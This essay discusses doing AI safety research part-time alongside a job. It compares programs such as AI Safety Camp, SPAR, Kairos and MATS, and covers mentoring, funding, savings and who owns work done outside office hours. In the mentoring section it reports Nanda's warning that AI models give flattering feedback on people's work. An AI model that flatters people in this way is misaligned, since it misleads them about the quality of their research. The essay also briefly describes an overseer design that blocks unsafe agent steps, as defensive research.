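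Much of the later use of camp research seems to happen inside the camp. At least seven of the 2026 projects had leads from 2025 teams. Three of them came from a five-person team that designed a "superego" for AI agents, a separate overseer that checks each planned step against general safety rules and the user's own limits, such as an allergy. It can block the step, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. The prototype needed little extra computation, but when the camp published its results, the team had only outlined how it would evaluate the design.

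Outside funders have also given $1.4 million to projects that began at AI Safety Camp, by the camp's count. Nearly two thirds of it went to two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI and one on whether AGI is inherently unsafe, so the total is a poor guide to the technical work. The organizers also count 10 organizations that alumni founded and 43 jobs that alumni took. Arb put the number of participants at 249 by early 2024, so even if each job went to a different person, only about 17 percent found one, and later camps have added many more participants.

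### What SPAR and Kairos count

According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* page, most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. Some of the research has appeared at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The page gives no totals, and preprints don't require peer review. SPAR papers also usually start from a mentor's question, so they are good evidence that a mentee can contribute to a team's research in 5 to 20 hours a week, but weaker evidence that the mentee could have chosen the question.

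Kairos counts about 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, then staff checked each match and left out employers they did not consider committed to safety. Kairos calls the figure conservative and believes its programs were the main reason a large share of these people moved into these roles. It bases this belief partly on surveys before and after each program and on the fact that many had not dealt with any other organization in the field.

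The 80 come from all of Kairos's programs, including Pathfinder, which supports students who run university groups, and some of the roles are in policy. Kairos does not give the total number of participants, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In fall 2025 it had 309 SPAR mentees on 80 projects and 65 Pathfinder fellows. At the same number of mentees per project, the spring 2026 round would have added about 500 people, for a total of roughly 875. Eighty is 9 percent of that. Including earlier rounds and other programs would lower the percentage, but it could rise later if more recent participants find jobs. The result is close to Arb's estimate for AISC, but the two are not directly comparable because Arb tried to exclude people who were already on their way to such roles.

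Until early 2026 Kairos had three staff and concentrated on programs that cost little for each extra participant. In February it decided to hire many more people and start new kinds of programs. It says it did this because more money was available, it was more confident that it could run ambitious projects, and it had changed its mind about whom the field lacked. By April it was arguing that AI safety had a greater shortage of generalists (people who can run projects and organizations) than of researchers. It has since raised $50 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

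Kairos is still expanding SPAR and plans to hire research managers to support its less experienced mentors. But its new strategy matters to anyone choosing how to spend their evenings. If Kairos is right, an experienced manager may have more to offer by helping to run a safety organization than by learning interpretability from scratch. Kairos has an interest in this conclusion, as it was hiring for ten such roles when it described the strategy. It also now considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to move people who already understand AI safety into full-time work, even though it runs the largest part-time research program.

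### Why MATS looks so much better

MATS publishes more impressive numbers. In 2026 it reported 527 alumni, more than 200 publications and over 12,300 citations, or about 60 citations per publication. Neither AISC nor SPAR offers a comparable total. But MATS lasts 10 weeks, which at 40 hours a week is 400 hours, nearly three times what AISC asks. It also pays $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. More than 80 percent of fellows get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which brings many of them to 1,400 hours or more. The extra time must account for some of the gap in output.

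Selection accounts for an unknown share of the rest. Suppose one program's participants have a 50 percent chance of ending up in AI safety anyway, and another's have a 5 percent chance. If each program raises that chance by 10 percentage points, the first can advertise a success rate of 60 percent and the second only 15 percent, even though both had the same effect. MATS can choose people with a strong record, and everyone it accepts can give up ten weeks for research. Some AISC participants go on to MATS, and both programs can then count the same career as a success.

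One person who has done both programs found MATS more useful, but guessed that AISC was about 50 times cheaper and thought that being part-time and online made it much easier to join. Another alumnus said that MATS could not have replaced AISC for them. Someone who can't leave their job for ten weeks can't do MATS anyway. For them, the useful comparison is between spending 140 hours on a team and spending them alone, and nobody seems to have made it.

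## What does full-time work add, and when is it worth leaving a job for it?

In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks the biggest opportunities to help with advanced AI come from a full-time job, or from the money it pays, because people are "generally far better at their jobs than they are at anything else". He offers little argument for this, but the difference in hours supports his view. Someone who works eight hours a week puts in about 400 hours a year, which a full-time worker does in ten weeks.

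Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, one of Byrnes's examples of a free-time project. Its founders later left their hedge fund to run it, so its history supports finding a project in your free time, as Byrnes suggests, and then carrying it out full-time, as Karnofsky suggests. Karnofsky names some work that suits people with other jobs, including forecasting and sitting on an organization's board, but he doesn't include alignment research.

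In 2023, soon after starting Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn called independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people. He argued that grants were hard to get, that many people work better in a team, and that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. He was hiring at the time and wanted funders to back more organizations, so he had a stake in the argument. It applies only partly to someone with a day job, who has an income but still works without a team.

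From the applications he saw, Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for every place. The low figure includes only people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one includes people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He admitted he had no solid method for the estimate. He also pointed out that employers in most industries expect new hires to be of little use for a few months and treat the cost as an investment. Safety organizations can choose people who are useful from the first day, so candidates have to pay for their own training. A day job leaves little time for half a year of training.

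### What an organization supplies besides hours

*"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a LessWrong essay, argues that working out what is happening in AI and what to do about it takes more than occasional off hours, because serious thinking needs long stretches of concentration. Part-timers can get some of this by grouping their hours. Someone who works one eight-hour Saturday instead of four two-hour evenings has to get back into the problem once rather than four times.

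Colleagues are harder to replace. One researcher who had given up income and career prospects to do alignment research alone thought they would be much more effective in a group, if only to share the routine coding and have someone point out mistakes. Another, in London, had spent nine months building skills and a few more on independent research, and had come close to getting jobs at Google DeepMind and Conjecture. Without feedback from experienced people, they struggled to tell whether to stick with an idea or try something else. Both were working full-time, which shows that someone who quits a job to gain hours still needs a research role to get colleagues.

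Compute is less of an obstacle for small projects than it used to be. Anyone can rent a data-center chip by the hour, and the makers of nnsight, a software library for interpretability, host large open models on which outsiders can run some experiments. But a company's own staff can study a model before release, compare versions from different points in training, and examine internal computations that the company never makes public. Outsiders who want to know how a leading model changed during training have no good substitute for that access.

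A software job may build engineering skills that newcomers lack. Nanda says his team often turns down promising researchers because their engineering isn't strong enough, and the only remedy he can suggest is working on large, complex codebases. People who do that for a bank or a retailer are already getting that practice in a paid job.

Leaving a job for research can also hurt a CV if the attempt fails. A researcher at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, warned that a couple of years of independent research with little output looks bad, whereas even a mediocre doctorate leaves someone with a title. The same researcher doubted that many people would become senior researchers without supervision. Einstein, whom someone offered in reply as a counterexample, was working full-time at the Swiss patent office during his miracle year of 1905, so his case supports part-time research more than quitting, though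 one genius is a poor guide to anyone else's chances. People with a day job avoid the CV problem because they can leave out evening research that produced nothing.

### What a mentor does in an hour a week

When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. The left-hand column below is based on his account of what a mentor contributes.

| What a mentor does | What a part-timer can try without a role |
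|---|---|
| Suggests research questions | Extend a recent paper, starting from its section on future work |
| Helps choose the next experiment | Rate the options privately, then ask a collaborator to rate them too |
| Presses for a change of direction | Set an end date and tell someone about it |
| Passes on research taste | Practice on published papers, which is slower |
| Points to earlier work and standard comparisons | Search the literature with an AI model |
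| Looks for flaws in results | Ask a model for harsh criticism, then post the work publicly |
| Notices missing skills | Ask people who do the job, since this is hard to see alone |
| Helps present the findings | Test a draft on readers who know the field |
| Provides motivation and accountability | Join a team that meets every week |
| Vouches for the person to employers | No substitute, except somebody else who has worked with them |

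AI models have made some of this easier to get since Möhn wished for a weekly call. Nanda warns that their feedback is flattering, and suggests telling the model that somebody else wrote the work. A model still can't give someone a reference, and it is unlikely to detect, unprompted, that they have spent a month avoiding the hard part of a project.

People can find a mentor outside a job. Nanda advises applying to programs and also emailing a paper's first author, who did most of the work, rather than its famous last author. The email should ask for something small, such as a chat about the paper, and link to work that builds on it. He sends anyone who emails him for mentorship to the MATS application form.

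However, part-timers need more of a mentor's time for each hour they work. Someone working 40 hours a week brings five times as many hours of new work to a weekly meeting as someone working 8. Meeting the part-timer every five weeks would even that out, but they could then spend a month on the wrong experiment before anyone objected. A mentor with one free hour a week therefore has good reason to give it to a full-timer.

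### The funding loop

In May 2023 the programmer Nicholas Kross explained why he was not yet doing alignment research full-time. He had to pay for rent and food, so he needed a grant or a job in the field. Anyone offering either would first want evidence that he knew what he was doing. Producing that evidence takes time and energy, and he was tired after work even though he had a comfortable remote job.

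Kross also worried that his best ideas might help companies build more powerful AI, in which case he shouldn't publish them and couldn't use them to impress anyone. He thought he was best at things like learning quickly and generating ideas, which no certificate measures. He had spent what he called an embarrassingly long time trying to get rich enough to fund the research himself. He remained cautiously optimistic, partly because he had seen an independent game developer very quickly become the head of a grant-funded alignment nonprofit.

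The loop affects training as well as jobs. One person applied to a program that teaches machine-learning engineering. The program rejected them and suggested they add safety projects to their rather empty GitHub page, but they couldn't do those projects until they had learned machine-learning engineering.

Spare-time work is one way to produce the first evidence of ability while a day job pays the bills, and it may take less time than people fear. In *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team says it would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. At 8 hours a week, 300 hours takes about nine months. An Anthropic hiring manager's test was to spend a few weeks adding a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fixing a very serious bug in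 one. Both tests date from before coding agents could do so much of the work, so passing one now proves less. Applicants probably now need to show that they chose a sensible question and checked the answer.

The loop also selects for people willing to take risks. One commenter described taking "weird career/financial risks" to get the money for full-time alignment work, and thought that more cautious people would save for years or decide they weren't good enough. The commenter regretted this, since caution is useful in safety research. Part-time research keeps some cautious people involved.

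### The argument over "Stop Applying"

Pauliina (2025), in *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, proposed breaking the loop by ignoring it. She had spent about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, and concluded that entry-level people could hardly get entry-level positions any more. She advises people to pick a risk, find out who is working on it and offer those people specific help for free. The advice is for people who meet four conditions:

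- they expect advanced AI soon;
- they have struggled to get a position in AI safety;
- they can motivate themselves;
- they have enough of a financial safety net.

The numbers support her complaint about applying. FIG's part-time research fellowship was fairly open to newcomers in 2023 but now accepts under 2 percent of applicants, according to a commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work*. If each application had an independent 2 percent chance of success, a person would need to send about 35 to have an even chance of at least one offer. At five hours each, that would take 175 hours, or about 22 weeks for someone who does research 8 hours a week. Real chances vary between people, and the reason one program rejects someone may lead others to do the same. Applying can still be useful. Another commenter became a better writer through the work tests and got useful feedback, although only people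 who pass the first round receive any.

Volunteering has led to jobs for some people. Myles H, a LessWrong user, began as a volunteer for the information site aisafety.info and now works at Redwood Research, a safety organization. Another user, plex, who encouraged Pauliina to write the post, handed over an organization to Bryce Robertson after he had volunteered there competently for a while. Supporters of the advice picked out these two successes, and both began with helping to run websites. Pauliina herself spent about two months on a topic close to alignment, disliked how slowly the feedback came, and moved toward campaigning for an international agreement. The debate is better evidence about getting into the field than about doing research in it. Sanyer, another commenter, thought the advice was a poor fit for policy work because newcomers without contacts or training can do harm there.

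Several replies came from people who would never meet the fourth condition. One pointed out that most people can find 4 to 8 hours a week alongside a job, and that starting in free time and quitting the job are separate decisions. Another couldn't afford to stop earning, so had organized mentoring programs and led an AI Safety Camp project part-time. They still applied for full-time roles, and suggested spending perhaps 80 percent of the available time on projects and 20 percent on applications. A third thought a job that leaves enough time for other work should count as a safety net, which would mean the advice already covers many part-timers.

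People disagreed most sharply about who should quit. One commenter had seen people pressured into leaving jobs or degrees to prove their commitment, when doing so would have put their families in financial trouble. Linda replied that anyone with dependents, or with no family or state to fall back on, should focus on earning money. They could save to fund themselves later or give perhaps 10 percent to support someone else. At the other extreme, one participant had worked full-time for five years without a salary and spent most of their savings. Under the EA Forum copy of *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a supporter of the advice added that volunteering is the better use of time only for people who are fairly good at the work. Part-time projects let people find that out before leaving a job.

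Competition was stiffer by late 2026, judging by the jump in applications to SPAR. In Pauliina's thread, one person said the field lacked money, while others said it had money but lacked mentors. Kairos's $50 million suggests money is now available for organizations, but 80,000 Hours says research jobs are hard to get because of a shortage of managers, which money doesn't fix quickly. Individuals can also apply for grants to change careers. In 2025 Nanda pointed to early-career funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It makes sense to apply for such a grant before resigning.

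In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety fellowships*, the LessWrong writer beyarkay describes planning to win a fellowship, quit a job and sell everything in a flat in South Africa, "hopefully in that order". Winning the fellowship before quitting removes most of the risk. Some employers may agree to unpaid leave for a ten-week fellowship.

### Someone who allowed six months

One senior software developer decided in 2022 to become a safety research engineer and allowed about six months for the switch. They won a grant and completed a bootcamp, but the stipend was not a stable income. They also emigrated that year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and they read English too slowly for the amount they had to read. They later judged that they had spent far too much time on theory and were clearly better suited to engineering.

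In 2023 they put 453 hours into an AI Safety Camp project over 10 to 12 months. It led to a paper at a NeurIPS workshop, but they thought the team should have published what it had when the camp ended. A bounty from the UK's AI Security Institute for a test of AI models worked better. The application took a few hours and the work took about three weeks. They valued the result more than their time in MATS or in ARENA, a training program for engineers. Two years after the decision, they had not reported getting a job as a research engineer.

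War and emigration make this an unusual case. But the camp project averaged only about 9 or 10 hours a week, and the bounty would have taken about 15 weeks at 8 hours a week, so both would have fitted around a job.

### Six months or two and a half years

Hobbhahn thought many applicants needed half a year of training. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,040 hours, which would take two and a half years at 8 hours a week. The table uses the median pay of a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, which 80,000 Hours puts at $222,000 in 2020. It also includes a compromise in which someone works four days a week at their job for 80 percent of their pay and spends 16 hours a week on research.

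| Choice | Research hours a week | Time to reach 1,040 hours | Pay given up, before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the job | 8 | 30 months | None |
| Work four days a week | 16 | 15 months | $55,500 |
| Leave the job | 40 | 6 months | $111,000 |

Most people earn less than this and would give up less, but they would also find it harder to save. Anyone who leaves needs runway, the time they can live on savings. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommended that people have at least six months more than they plan to use, and preferably a year more. For a six-month attempt, that means 12 to 18 months, or $48,000 to $72,000 for someone who spends $4,000 a month. The same commenter suggested that people with less than three years' runway could start research in the evenings while working a well-paid job they don't care about much. Elsewhere, a healthy person without children guessed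 that people in their late twenties or early thirties need 18 to 36 months.

Someone starting with nothing and saving $2,000 a month would take two to three years to save 12 to 18 months of living expenses. At 8 hours a week, they would do 830 to 1,250 hours of research in that time, which is roughly the work they were planning to leave their job to do. Quitting right away is therefore realistic only for people who already have savings.

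The choice also depends on when you expect advanced AI to arrive. Suppose that 1,040 hours is enough to get hired, that the job search takes another six months, and that only work done before advanced AI arrives counts. Someone who leaves their job starts a safety job after one year, and someone who stays starts after three. If advanced AI arrives in three years, the person who leaves gets two years of full-time safety work and the person who stays gets none. If it arrives in ten, they get nine and seven years, so the two years lost by staying are a much smaller share of the total.

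Neither person can be sure of being hired. With a 10 percent chance, the two-year head start is worth only 0.2 years on average and costs $222,000 in lost pay, including during the job search. With a 50 percent chance, it is worth one year on average. Each person's estimate of their own ability therefore matters as much as their forecast about AI, and a few months of evening projects can improve that estimate at almost no cost, even if they only lead to a rejection with comments.

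Expecting advanced AI soon is also a reason to be careful with money. The commenter who recommended extra runway warned that automation might have disrupted the job market by the time someone needed to go back to work.

People can also donate part of the salary. Ten percent of a $222,000 salary over two and a half years is $55,500, slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund paid for a year of one person's training, according to Arb Research. In Pauliina's thread, one commenter thought that saving up to fund oneself was usually the most cost-effective donation for people with good judgment. Another disagreed, arguing that work done now is worth more than work done years later, and that a grantmaker has already vetted the person the donation would fund. The second argument seems stronger for anyone who has no results yet.

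On these figures, leaving without an offer makes sense mainly for someone who has savings, no dependents, evening work that has already impressed researchers, and a project that needs full weeks of work. Most others would do better to keep their jobs, ask about a four-day week and apply selectively.

### Who owns work done in the evening?

People who stay in their job should check their contract before they publish anything. Many technology companies require employees to sign over their inventions, sometimes including those made at home. Section 2870 of the California Labor Code prevents employers from claiming an invention that an employee developed entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. But this doesn't cover inventions that result from the employee's work for the employer, or that relate to the employer's business or its actual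 or demonstrably anticipated research.

The exception for related work could cover much alignment research. An engineer at a company that builds language models may have no protection for an interpretability tool, even one written outside work hours on a personal laptop. Someone who works for a furniture retailer is probably protected, unless the retailer is developing its own AI tools. In court, the employee has to prove that the protection applies.

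Part-timers should therefore use their own computer, cloud account and AI subscription, and keep dated records. Anyone whose employer works on AI should get written permission before joining a team, because teammates can't safely release code that a member's employer might own. The statute doesn't override confidentiality duties, and other states and countries have different rules. Someone who moves to a safety organization can still face this ownership problem, because alignment research is then their employer's business.
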